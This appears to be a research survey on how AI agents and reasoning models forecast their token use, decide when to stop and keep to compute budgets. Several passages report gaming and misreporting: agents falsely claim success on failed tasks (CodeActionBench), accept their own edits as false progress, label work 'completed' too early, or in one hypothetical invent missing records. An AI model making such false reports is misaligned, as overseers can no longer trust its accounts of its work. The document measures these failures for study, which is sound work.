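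On a run that succeeds, a range from *L* to *H* scores 1 − (*H* − *L*)/*R* if it contains *R*, the number of tokens remaining. Negative scores are raised to zero, and any other answer scores zero. Narrow ranges score so much higher that a model does best by giving ranges that often miss. Suppose a run needs between 1,000 and 3,000 more tokens, with every number equally likely. A range of 1,200 to 3,000 contains the true number 90 percent of the time but scores only 0.14 on average. A range of 1,900 to 3,000 contains it 55 percent of the time and averages 0.30, which is about the best possible. A low hit rate therefore does not by itself mean that the forecasts are bad. On the bug reports, GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true number 44 percent of the time and Opus 4.7's only 30 percent, but Opus had the higher average score (0.160 against 0.115).

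For all 20 combinations of model and task, forecasts were too low more often than too high. This agrees with other tests of coding agents, where token forecasts were also low. Weaker models were more optimistic. Skill at the task correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting (about 0.35).

Models also recognized failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget, and this share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Some of this delay is unavoidable for any forecaster when only failed runs are counted. If a run still has a 60 percent chance of success, "possible" is the right verdict, even though 40 percent of such runs will fail. But the models were generally optimistic, so this probably does not explain the whole delay.

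### Stopping at the first "impossible"

Lin and colleagues calculated that if a program had ended each run at the first "impossible", it would have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model.

Whether stopping runs early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 100 runs cost $2 each and 40 of them fail. A rule that halves the tokens used in failed runs saves $40. If it also stops three runs that would have succeeded, it is a net gain only if each success is worth less than about $15.

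The combined figures cover very different tasks:

| Task | Tokens saved in failed runs | Wrong "impossible" verdicts, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0–19% | 2 |
| Puzzles | 11–48% | 15 |
| Bug reports | 7–51% | 0 |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 545 |

Nearly all the wrong verdicts, and the largest savings, came from the warehouse task. It has no natural pass mark, so Lin and colleagues set a cash target and resource limits for each recorded run so that half the runs met them. The model had to say whether a run would reach a goal that the agent had not been given while it worked. The bug reports are better evidence about coding agents, and the rule appears to save tokens there without losing any fixes. However, there were only 64 runs per model, and Lin and colleagues sampled at most 512 turns from each model's runs, out of as many as 3,715. A wrong verdict at one of the other turns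 would not appear in the table.

### Training the forecasts

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make forecasts for simple box-pushing puzzles. Half the test cases were solvable within the budget, so random guessing would have been right about 50 percent of the time. Before training, the model correctly judged whether a puzzle was still solvable only 25.5 percent of the time. After training on examples with the right answers, it was correct about 90 percent of the time. Much of the improvement probably came from learning to answer in the required form.

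Ranges were harder to learn. The untrained model's ranges contained the true number 10.5 percent of the time, a measure called coverage. Training on examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded good forecasts, raised coverage to 47 percent, and the middle of the range was typically off by 28 percent. The reward used the same formula as the score, so it didn't favour high coverage. The version that earned the most reward had only 28 percent coverage, while a version trained to give very wide ranges had about 90 percent and earned much less. The 47 percent therefore partly reflects what Lin and colleagues chose to reward. It is also specific to these puzzles, since trained models reached 57 percent on search questions and 79 percent on warehouse costs.

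Reinforcement learning without the examples failed. In two attempts the model learned to answer "impossible" every time, and in a third it gave single numbers instead of ranges. Training on one task also helped little on another, where models kept 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on the original task. A developer would probably have to train a forecaster on records of the same kind of work it will forecast.

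When a model hasn't been trained to report how a task is going, a separate program may be able to find out more by reading the model's internal activity. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted success on command-line, database and Python tasks better from the internal activity of three small models than from the text the models produced. This gives an external controller that can read this activity an advantage over an agent that has to state its confidence in words.

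### Progress reports checked against the true state

To stop at the right time, an agent also has to know when its work is done. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested this with agents that help simulated customers fix phone faults. They told each agent to end every message with a label for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. They replayed the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation to find the true stage. Four of the eleven models that did the full test mostly left the label out. The table shows how often some of the others chose the right label.

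| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |

The figures for Sol and Astra are scored without counting extra formatting around their replies as an error, which it would be under a strict reading. Claude Opus 5 did most of the same tasks and was right 95 percent of the time mid-task and 64 percent of the time after finishing.

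The mid-task drop in the older models is less serious for stopping than it looks. In the models that did worst mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels named a stage the agent had already passed, and software acting on those labels would still let the run continue. An agent that has fixed one fault and is investigating the next might reasonably say that it is gathering information, and three of the models were most likely to get every mid-task label wrong on tasks with several faults. The other 10 to 18 percent of wrong labels were "completed", which could end a run too soon. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 94 percent of its mid-task reports, so at that rate roughly 9 to 17 percent of all its mid-task reports would be a premature "completed".

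The newer models have the opposite weakness, reporting well during the work but often failing to report that it is finished. GPT-6 Astra never chose "completed" in the 18 reports it made after correctly passing a customer to a human agent, perhaps because the customer's problem still existed. On other tasks, it never chose "completed" in the 42 reports it made after finishing the work but before the customer had confirmed that the fix worked. It chose "completed" in 65 of the remaining 75 reports after completion. Some of these errors may be reasonable caution, since waiting for confirmation is sensible if the agent can't see the customer's phone. But waiting adds messages, and a program that ends the run only when the model reports "completed" would keep it going.

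The pattern also depends on the test. Wang and colleagues wrote 12 scripted scenarios in which they could ask the agent for a report at any point, such as after it had moved a meeting but before it had told the participants. When the older models failed mid-task, they mostly omitted the report or took the next action instead. Claude Opus 5 correctly reported completion 98.8 percent of the time. False reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, even though the true progress was the same.

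Relying on such reports can reduce the number of tasks agents finish. In complete runs, the completion rate was 13 percentage points lower for agents that had to write a stage label to keep going than for agents whose runs ended when they stopped calling tools. A missing label ended 22.7 percent of the runs that depended on labels, while a premature "completed" ended 1.6 percent. The two groups also had different instructions, so the rule for ending a run may not explain the whole difference.

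Even a clear definition of success may not help an agent that doesn't check its work against it. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) gave an agent five visible requirements for a web page, such as an email field and exactly three steps. After the page met all five, the agent kept polishing the wording and accepted its own edits as progress. It accepted false progress at a rate of 0.50, while a separate judge that compared each edit with the requirements had a rate of zero. When the measure of success was hidden, the judge's rate was 0.44, so a separate judge helps mainly when it can see that measure.

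### What replaying recorded runs leaves untested

In a replay, the model makes its forecast after the run is over, when the answer can no longer affect the work, so replays don't test whether an agent that judges a task impossible would stop. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) treats judging and acting on that judgment as separate abilities. In its example, a user asks an agent to recover eleven records when only five ever existed. The agent might notice this and still carry on, or invent the missing six. The contract experiment is the most direct test here of models acting on their own forecasts, but it covered only the decision to begin.

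Lin and colleagues kept forecasting out of the live run because the tokens it uses would have been mixed with those used for the task. The savings they report therefore don't include the tokens needed to ask for a forecast at every turn. Frequent questions might also change how the agent works, for better or worse. They also recorded the runs without a budget limit, and an agent that knew its limit might have taken a shorter route.

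A recording also has only one ending, so it can't show how likely the run was to succeed from a given turn. Researchers could estimate that by continuing many copies of the run from the same turn.

A good forecast doesn't guarantee that intervening will help. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* points out that any intervention rescues some failing runs and disrupts others that would have passed. In its experiments, a prompt change that helped a weak coding agent made a strong one fix fewer bugs. Li and colleagues got better results by letting the agent finish and retrying when its final confidence was low than by intervening partway through. Waiting until the end uses the forecast when it is most reliable, but it saves no compute on the first attempt.

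### Whether newer models do better

A model can become less overconfident without getting better at forecasting. A model that always gives itself a 90 percent chance of success is overconfident by 68 points if it succeeds 22 percent of the time, but by 15 points if it succeeds 75 percent. Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence fell steadily across successive Claude models on the short Python tasks, and discrimination also appeared to improve. They found no such trend among the GPT and Llama models.

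*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two small ones on command-line tasks. Before starting, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 points, and the small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. GLM-5.2 was also better at recognizing success. When choosing among 32 finished attempts at each task, it picked a successful one 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 and 55 percent for the small models and 42 percent for a random choice. A perfect judge would have reached 85 percent. On one task, only one of the 32 attempts had passed, but one of the small models judged 31 successful.

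The newest models still sometimes claim success when they have failed. In *CodeActionBench*, Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents control a simulated robot and compared their claims with a hidden check of the result. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73 percent of its attempts and claimed success in 15 percent of its failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 45 to 49 percent of its attempts and falsely claimed success in 27 percent of its failed attempts in one harness and 34 percent in another. Like Wang and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues checked reports about the current state of the work and did not ask for probabilities. Their results therefore don't show whether the newest models can tell halfway through a run that it will fail.

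## Experiments on when reasoning models should stop

A reasoning model without tools is the simplest system for comparing the two designs. A marker separates its reasoning from its answer, so a researcher can insert the marker at any point to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. Many of the experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, or AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

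### A price on thinking during training

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into a training reward. For a question *x*, a chain of reasoning *z* and a correct answer *y*, the reward is

log π(*y* | *z*, *x*) − log π(*y* | *x*) − γ *l*(*z*)

The first term is the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer after the reasoning, and the second is the same without the reasoning. *l*(*z*) is the number of tokens in the chain, and γ is the penalty per token, which De Sabbata and colleagues set at 0.1.

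Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1 before reasoning. A chain of 20 tokens raises this to 0.4, and a chain of 30 tokens raises it to 0.9, so the natural logarithm of the probability rises by 1.39 and 2.20. The reward is this increase minus a penalty for each token. With a penalty of 0.1 per token, the rewards are −0.61 and −0.80, so the shorter chain is better. With a penalty of 0.05, they are 0.39 and 0.70, so the longer chain is better.

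In each round of training, the model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with above-average rewards for that question. This departs from the theory, in which an agent skips any computation with a negative value. The 20-token chain above has a negative reward at the higher per-token penalty, but the researchers would still train on it if the other chains had lower rewards. The method teaches a model to prefer shorter and more useful reasoning, but it doesn't directly test whether reasoning was worthwhile at all.

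The trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5 percent with 146 tokens of reasoning per question. A version trained with rewards only for correct answers scored 61.9 percent with 215 tokens, and the original model, prompted with worked examples, scored 56.4 percent with 254. Across three models, De Sabbata and colleagues reported token savings of 23 to 45 percent. Another version of the paper reports 20 to 37 percent, and the workshop version of *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* reports 47 percent. The trained models also reasoned less on easy questions than on hard ones, so the training did more than shorten all reasoning equally. But De Sabbata and colleagues did not compare the trained models with a token cap, which might have saved as many tokens.

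### Three ways to control length

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions, then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call budget forcing. Their software inserts an end marker to shorten the reasoning, or removes the marker and adds the word "Wait" to lengthen it. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and generated the end marker. After the software replaced the marker with "Wait", the model reread the question and found three.

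Extending the reasoning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 percent. That is a gain of two problems out of 30, which is weak evidence that the extra reasoning helped. The gains levelled off after six extensions, and too many extensions could send the model into loops.

**Training a model to meet a stated length.** Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for *n* tokens" to each question, with *n* between 100 and 4,000, and trained a small model with this reward:

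(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |*n* − tokens written|

A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns 0.7, and a wrong answer of exactly the target length earns 0. A second version treats *n* as a maximum. In that version, a correct answer earns about half a point at the limit, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer.

At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained model scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model under budget forcing, which often cut it off in the middle of a step. The trained model's average length was within about 3 percent of the target in mathematics and 20 to 40 percent off in other subjects. Single answers may miss the target by more, because long and short answers can cancel out in the average. Other developers adopted the method within months. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes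 using both rewards with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

**Stating a budget in the prompt.** *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes a method that combines self-chosen and imposed budgets. The model first estimates how many tokens a question needs, and the prompt then includes that estimate as a budget. The method saves tokens without losing accuracy only if the budget is within a reasonable range.

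Models without special training often exceed such budgets. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, their model stayed within it in only 40 percent of test runs. When they limited the number of steps instead, it wrote fewer but longer steps. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) asked three newer models to choose a token budget for each problem, then told them that the budget was strict. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to it on 36.6 percent of problems, GLM 5.1 on 16 percent and Kimi K2.5 on 6 percent. Their accuracy still rose by 2 to 8 percentage points, so the instruction seems to work as a request to be brief. A model without tools also can't check how many tokens it has used, whereas GPT-6 Astra could check a clock when it worked for a requested time.

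### Caps that turn into habits

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a limit imposed during training can determine when a model later chooses to stop. Developers usually cap the length of answers during training to save compute, and an answer that reaches the cap earns no reward. The researchers trained three small open models this way and then tested them with much larger budgets. The table shows AIME accuracy for one of them, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens.

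| Token budget in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Training helped greatly near the cap, but it removed the benefit of larger budgets. With 64,000 tokens available, the original model used 27,000 on average and the trained model about 6,000. A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would see a large improvement but would not see that the model had stopped benefiting from larger budgets.

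Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether budget forcing would work better on models trained by reinforcement learning. It barely worked when Zavidnyi and colleagues tried it on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens. Adding "Wait" up to four times made the model write about 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME score with a 64,000-token budget didn't change. Its scores rose by 2.7 points on science questions and 5 points on programming problems. The extended reasoning was still far shorter than the original model's, so a stronger intervention might do more.

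Further tests linked the effect to answers that reached the cap. After training on GSM8K, whose problems need less reasoning, the model lost only 6.8 points at the largest budget. Letting the model give an answer after each cut during training largely removed the effect, but also removed most of the improvement at 8,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on artificially shortened solutions reproduced the effect, while fine-tuning on naturally short ones did not.

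A model may therefore stop because it was trained with a token cap, rather than because more thinking isn't worthwhile. In that case, raising the current cap won't help. Aggarwal and Welleck's model may have this weakness too, since they also trained it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. Stopping early is useful, however, on tasks where the original model overthinks. On science questions, the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with the 8,000-token cap scored only 2.2 points below the original at the largest budget and used less than half as many tokens.

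### Learned stopping against a fixed cut

A program can also watch the reasoning and learn when to end it. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, used a program that interrupts the model at set points and asks for a provisional answer. In one of their examples, two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question asks for the older one's age in ten years. The correct answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens, and its provisional answers were:

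| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops when two answers in a row agree would stop after 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is the person's present age. A rule that waits for three matching answers in a row would give the right answer but save almost no compute. Stopping at a fixed 512 tokens would give the right answer with half the compute, but nobody could know in advance to choose 512 for this question.

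Dong and colleagues trained a small classifier to combine signals from the provisional answers, such as the model's confidence and whether successive answers agreed. They compared it with fixed cuts, holding both to the same limit on "lost" questions, which the model would have answered correctly if it had finished reasoning. This is fairer than comparing each method with full reasoning, because a rule can always save tokens by accepting more mistakes. They also counted the tokens used to produce the provisional answers.

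Across 15 combinations of model and task, the learned rule saved an average of 22.7 percent of tokens and the fixed cut 20.5 percent, but the results varied widely. With the model Qwen3-32B on GSM8K and at most 5 percent of questions lost, the learned rule saved about 51 percent and the fixed cut 33.6 percent. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, the learned rule saved 14.3 percentage points less than the fixed cut. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better method changed as the permitted loss rose from 5 to 20 percent.

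A fixed cut interrupts the model only once and avoids errors in judging individual questions. Always using the fixed cut would lose up to 17 points of saving, depending on the workload, and always using the learned rule would lose up to 27.4. Choosing between them based on records of the same kind of question kept the loss to 4 points or less, except on a task with only 99 such records.

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a small model on a local device. A program reads the model's internal activity every 16 tokens and ends the reasoning when the answer seems settled. If the model is still unsure, a larger model in the cloud takes over. For GSM8K, Farzaneh and Simeone replaced the learned stopping rule with fixed cutoffs and left the rest unchanged.

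| Stopping rule | Correct | Sent to the cloud | Tokens of reasoning on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, no cloud | 85.6% | 0% | 180 |
| Fixed cut at 48 tokens | 91.3% | 19.0% | 48 |
| Fixed cut at 80 tokens | 93.3% | 15.9% | 80 |
| Fixed cut at 112 tokens | 91.3% | 14.4% | 109 |
| Learned rule | 91.3% | 22.1% | 17 |

Farzaneh and Simeone conclude that the learned rule matches the best fixed cut with far fewer tokens, but the cut at 80 tokens got more answers right and used the cloud less. The difference is small. With 195 problems in each test set, the rise from 91.3 to 93.3 percent is about four problems, and so is the fall when the cut moves to 112 tokens. The learned rule averaged 89.0 percent over 50 random splits of the data, which differs from its score here by more than either change.

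The learned rule's saving on the device may also have little to do with adapting to each problem. If the program first checks after 16 tokens, an average of 17 means it stopped at the first check more than 90% of the time. The rule would then be almost the same as a fixed cutoff at 16 tokens, but the shortest fixed cutoff in the comparison was 48.

The token counts also exclude the larger model in the cloud. That model wrote an average of 741 reasoning tokens per problem, and each token takes roughly twice the compute because the model has twice as many parameters. If the problems sent to it are typical, the learned rule used the equivalent of about 345 small-model tokens per problem, and the fixed 80-token cut used about 315. The learned rule saves more of the device's battery, but the fixed cut probably uses less total compute.

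Other work better supports the idea that accuracy can peak at an intermediate length. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stopped five models at random points and generated eight answers from each point. Accuracy sometimes fell at later points by more than chance would explain. Among coding agents, too, the runs of a task that used the most compute did not give the best results.

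### One budget for several problems

When several problems share a budget, a model has to compare them, because time spent on one is no longer available for the others. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Qi and Sun (2026) gave models "exams" of three mathematics problems with a total budget of 512 or 1,024 tokens. The model sees all three problems at once but must take them in a fixed order, and it can skip any of them.

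They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in two stages. Fine-tuning taught it to predict how long each problem would take, in broad ranges such as 256 to 512 tokens, and to skip problems it could not solve. Reinforcement learning then gave it a point for each answer that was correct and fell within the predicted range. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of three with 512 tokens, both on exams that put harder problems early and on the same problems in an easier order.

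| Model | Hard problems early | Easier order |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.49 | 1.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 1.18 |
| Small model, untrained | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Small model, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned, with an external program choosing the problems | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 1.08 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 is hundreds of times larger than the trained model, but when hard problems came early, it used up the budget on them and lost two thirds of its score. The trained model lost 14 percent. (Zhao and colleagues define "regret" as this lost share, but their published figures divide the loss by the lower score, so they can exceed 1.) On the less demanding exams with 1,024 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 1.33 and the trained model 1.13. Training had taught the small model to manage a tight budget, but it was still worse at mathematics.

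The external program used the fine-tuned model's predictions to order the problems, starting with those predicted to be shortest. It did about as well as the model alone. Reinforcement learning added another 0.12 points, but the score in the easier order also rose, so part of the gain probably came from solving problems better rather than from dividing the budget better.

TRIAGE requires more planning. A model sees 30 problems and a budget, typically half of what it would use to attempt them all. Before starting any, it must choose which to attempt, put them in order and assign tokens to each. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta then score the plan in two ways. In the advisory version, each problem runs to its natural end until the total budget runs out. In the enforced version, the model's own figure for each problem becomes a hard limit, and the whole amount counts as spent even if the model finishes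 early. The score is

(problems solved − problems solved by a random plan) / (problems solved by a perfect plan − problems solved by a random plan)

so a random plan scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Suppose every problem takes 10,000 tokens, the model can solve 20 of the 30, and the budget is 150,000. A perfect plan solves 15, and a random one attempts 15 and solves 10 on average. Now suppose the model lists all 30 in random order and gives each 5,000 tokens. In the advisory version, the 5,000-token limits have no effect, so the plan does as well as a random one and scores 0. In the enforced version, every attempt is cut off before it finishes, so the plan solves nothing and scores (0 − 10)/(15 − 10) = −2.

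Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested 30 model configurations, and the results were similar to this example. Many had positive advisory scores, although none was among the best in all four subjects. Most enforced scores were negative, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning scored above zero in every subject. Without extended reasoning, Kimi K2.5 averaged 0.53 on advisory plans and −0.25 on enforced ones. With it, the averages fell to 0.46 and −0.71 because the model's answers grew longer and exceeded its own limits more often. Models often chose sensible problems but gave them too few tokens, which is consistent with the low token forecasts of coding agents.

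Some models also failed to leave out impossible problems. When every problem in the set was unsolvable, Gemini 2.5 Flash excluded about three quarters of them, while Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B excluded less than 8 percent.

The formula never limits the random plan on a single problem, so the negative scores don't mean that random planning is better under hard limits. The experiments show that models divide a budget badly without training. Neither tested the simplest imposed rule, an equal share of the budget for each problem, so they don't show that a fixed division would be better.

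### Why short answers may flatter both designs

Most of these tasks have answers of a few characters that a program can check, which makes learned stopping appear to need little compute. A provisional answer to the question about ages took four or five tokens. Nguyen and colleagues found that an answer to a programming problem averages about 600 tokens, and that the first tokens are usually a standard template that reveals little. They had to allow five times as many tokens for provisional answers to these problems, and they left out the methods that need a complete answer each time.

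Short answers also make a fixed cutoff look less harmful, because a model can give one at any moment, like an interruptible algorithm. Zavidnyi and colleagues cut off the original Qwen3.5-4B at about 4,000 tokens and made it answer. Its score rose by 56 points on multiple-choice science questions but by only 9 on AIME. The model had run out of tokens on 96 percent of the science questions, which have four options each, so random guessing alone would have added about 24 points.

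Checking only the final answer can also miss damage to the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found that some correct answers after an early stop had weaker reasoning behind them. They also found that a model may continue to reason after the end marker, in the part of its output that should contain only the answer. When that happens, counting only thinking tokens overstates how many tokens the early stop saved.

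Benchmarks also provide many similar questions for setting a cap or training a stopping rule. When Dong and colleagues set a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, the rule lost more than the permitted 5 percent of questions in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks.

In Farzaneh and Simeone's results, the effect of shorter reasoning on accuracy depended on the task. On GSM8K, their learned rule cut the small model's reasoning from 173 tokens to 18, and accuracy stayed at 85 percent even with no help from the cloud. On short programming problems, it cut the reasoning from 1,183 tokens to 422, and the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 72 to 62 percent.

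## Experiments on tool-using agents under a budget

Researchers have tested three ways of limiting agents that use tools: a cap the agent doesn't know about, a budget it can see, and an external controller. Most experiments test two of the three.

A fair comparison requires two agents to use the same amount of resources, and giving them the same cap doesn't ensure that. If one agent makes 14 of its 100 permitted tool calls and another makes 80, the second may do better only because it made more calls.

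### Showing a search agent what it has left

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer hard questions by searching the web. One tool runs a search and returns titles and snippets, and the other fetches a whole page. Each tool has its own budget of calls, and the run ends when the agent answers or either budget runs out. The researchers limited calls instead of tokens because calls determine how much outside information an agent can reach. They also thought it impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps.

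Budget Tracker adds a few lines of text to the agent's history. At the start, the agent gets brief advice on how to use its tools at different budget levels. After every tool result, it sees how many calls it has used and how many remain for each tool, and is instructed to make the best use of the remaining calls. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

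| Agent | Cap per tool | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget hidden | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| Budget hidden | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| Budget hidden | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| Budget shown | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the hidden cap from 10 to 100 improved the agent's score by 2.3 points and cost an extra 4.7 cents per question. Keeping the cap at 10 but showing it to the agent improved the score by 2.5 points for an extra 1.6 cents. Some of the second gain may come from doing more work, since the informed agent opened almost twice as many pages as the uninformed one under the same cap. But the informed agent also beat the uninformed agent with a cap of 30, which spent more.

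The tracker's effect is small. With 100 calls per tool, it raised scores by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three sets of questions, and some scores varied by about 2 points between runs. However, all nine scores rose, which would be unlikely if the tracker did nothing.

The uninformed agent used only about 14 of its 100 searches, so the cap rarely stopped it. It stopped because it believed it had found the answer or because it was stuck. In theory, a cap can't help an agent that stops too early, but making the budget visible helped here by prompting the agent to continue.

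### Planning and checking within the budget

BATS, a larger system that Liu and colleagues built around the tracker, also changes how the agent plans and when it accepts an answer. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into those that can produce candidates and those that can only check one. If the question asks for a novelist who won a certain regional prize and once trained as a vet, the agent can take candidates from the list of prizewinners and then check which of them trained as a vet. It keeps its plan as a branching checklist that includes failed steps, to avoid repeating them. It widens or narrows its search according to how many tool calls it has left.

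When the agent proposes an answer, BATS marks each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify. It then accepts the answer, continues the same line of investigation or switches to another. It switches if it finds a contradiction, or if too few tool calls remain to pursue the current line. If the run continues, a short summary replaces the full history, so the agent has less to re-read.

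With 100 calls per tool, BATS scored 24.6 percent on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6 percent for the ordinary agent. About 2 points of the gain came from seeing the budget and 4 from planning and checking. The other 6, half of the gain, came from overriding the agent's judgement that it had finished. Instead of stopping at the first accepted answer, BATS kept making new attempts until a budget ran out, and a model then picked the best answer.

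The two agents didn't spend equal amounts in this comparison, because the ordinary agent left most of its budget unused. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran the ordinary agent repeatedly until it had used the whole budget, and took its most common answer. On a sample of 200 questions, BATS was more accurate at every budget and cost a similar amount or less, so extra calls alone don't explain its advantage. All the models date from 2025, and newer ones may need less help.

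### Training an agent to keep to any budget

Smaller models may not respond to a visible budget at all. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* tested Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to carry out requests in simulated apps. When shown a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed only 37 percent of tasks within it, and the smaller model completed 19 percent.

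The researchers, from Apple and the University of Oxford, then trained the models with budgets that changed from run to run, and compared ten rewards that depend on the budget. In the table, *R* is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it fails, and *c* is the amount it used divided by its budget. The last three columns show each reward's value for an agent with a budget of 20 steps.

| Reward | If *c* is at most 1 | If *c* is above 1 | Success in 25 steps | Failure in 15 steps | Failure in 25 steps |
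|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | *R* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dual | *R* | *R* − ½ min(*c* − 1, 1) − Λ | 0.875 − Λ | 0 | −0.125 − Λ |

Λ is a penalty between 0 and 0.5 that training adjusts separately for each budget, according to how often the agent exceeds that budget. Under Dual, a success over budget is worth more than a failure within budget, except that both are worth zero when the agent uses at least twice its budget and Λ is at its maximum. Under Gate, the two are worth the same, and under Gate-Neg, the success over budget is worth less.

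The results follow this ordering. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets best, but their rate of success within the budget averaged 6.0 points below that of the best reward at each budget. The gap was 3.3 points for Gate and 2.9 for Dual. Most comparisons used a single training run, so the order of Gate and Dual could easily change.

The training needed a penalty for overspending. Agents trained only to complete tasks saw the same budget figures but used about the same amount at every budget. The penalty also worked better than a hard cutoff. When the harness ended each training run at its budget, the gap to the best reward was 7.6 points. Gate gives the same rewards as the cutoff but lets an overspending run finish, so the agent can learn from the steps it took after the budget ran out.

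Reasoning models trained under a single cap stopped benefiting from larger budgets. The AppWorld agents trained with many stated budgets, and they generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger. They also kept much of their advantage at budgets not used in training and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

An agent can also meet a step budget partly by doing more in each step, so its compute use doesn't fall in proportion to the number of steps. With 10 steps, agents trained with three of the rewards made about 1.9 calls to the apps per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32 steps. The instructions had recommended batching calls.

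The trained agents still overspent sometimes, so a strict budget needs an enforced cutoff as well. The experiments tested agents that knew their budgets, but they did not include an external controller.

### Forecasting the rest of a run from outside

Ouyang and colleagues built their controller around TokenCast, a program that forecasts token use from records of earlier runs. It treats a run as a series of segments and describes each with three numbers: how many calls it contains, how much it lengthens the history, and how many tokens it uses beyond re-reading the history it started with. For two segments A and B in a row, the third number is

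*b*(A) + *b*(B) + *n*(B) × *g*(A)

where *b* is the extra token use, *n* the number of calls and *g* the growth of the history. Suppose an agent adds 10,000 tokens to its history by reading files, then makes ten calls to test a patch. Each of those calls re-reads the added text, so the reading makes the testing 100,000 tokens more expensive. The program revises its forecast after every call, using information such as the length of the last request and the number of calls without progress. All this takes about 33 milliseconds per run and no extra model calls.

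Before a run, TokenCast's 90 percent ranges contained the true token total 82.0 percent of the time, compared with 52.7 percent for the agent's own ranges. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide, but it still did better by a factor of about two on a score that penalizes both width and misses. Once calls had been completed, TokenCast's ranges for the remaining tokens contained the true number 91.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.0 percent for the agent's.

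The program also made better use of what happened during the run than the agent did. On bug reports with GPT-5.4, the program's average error fell from 144,000 tokens before the run to 80,000 during it, but mainly because less work remained. As a share of the tokens still to come, its error fell only from 30 to 28 percent, while the agent's rose from 32 to 44 percent.

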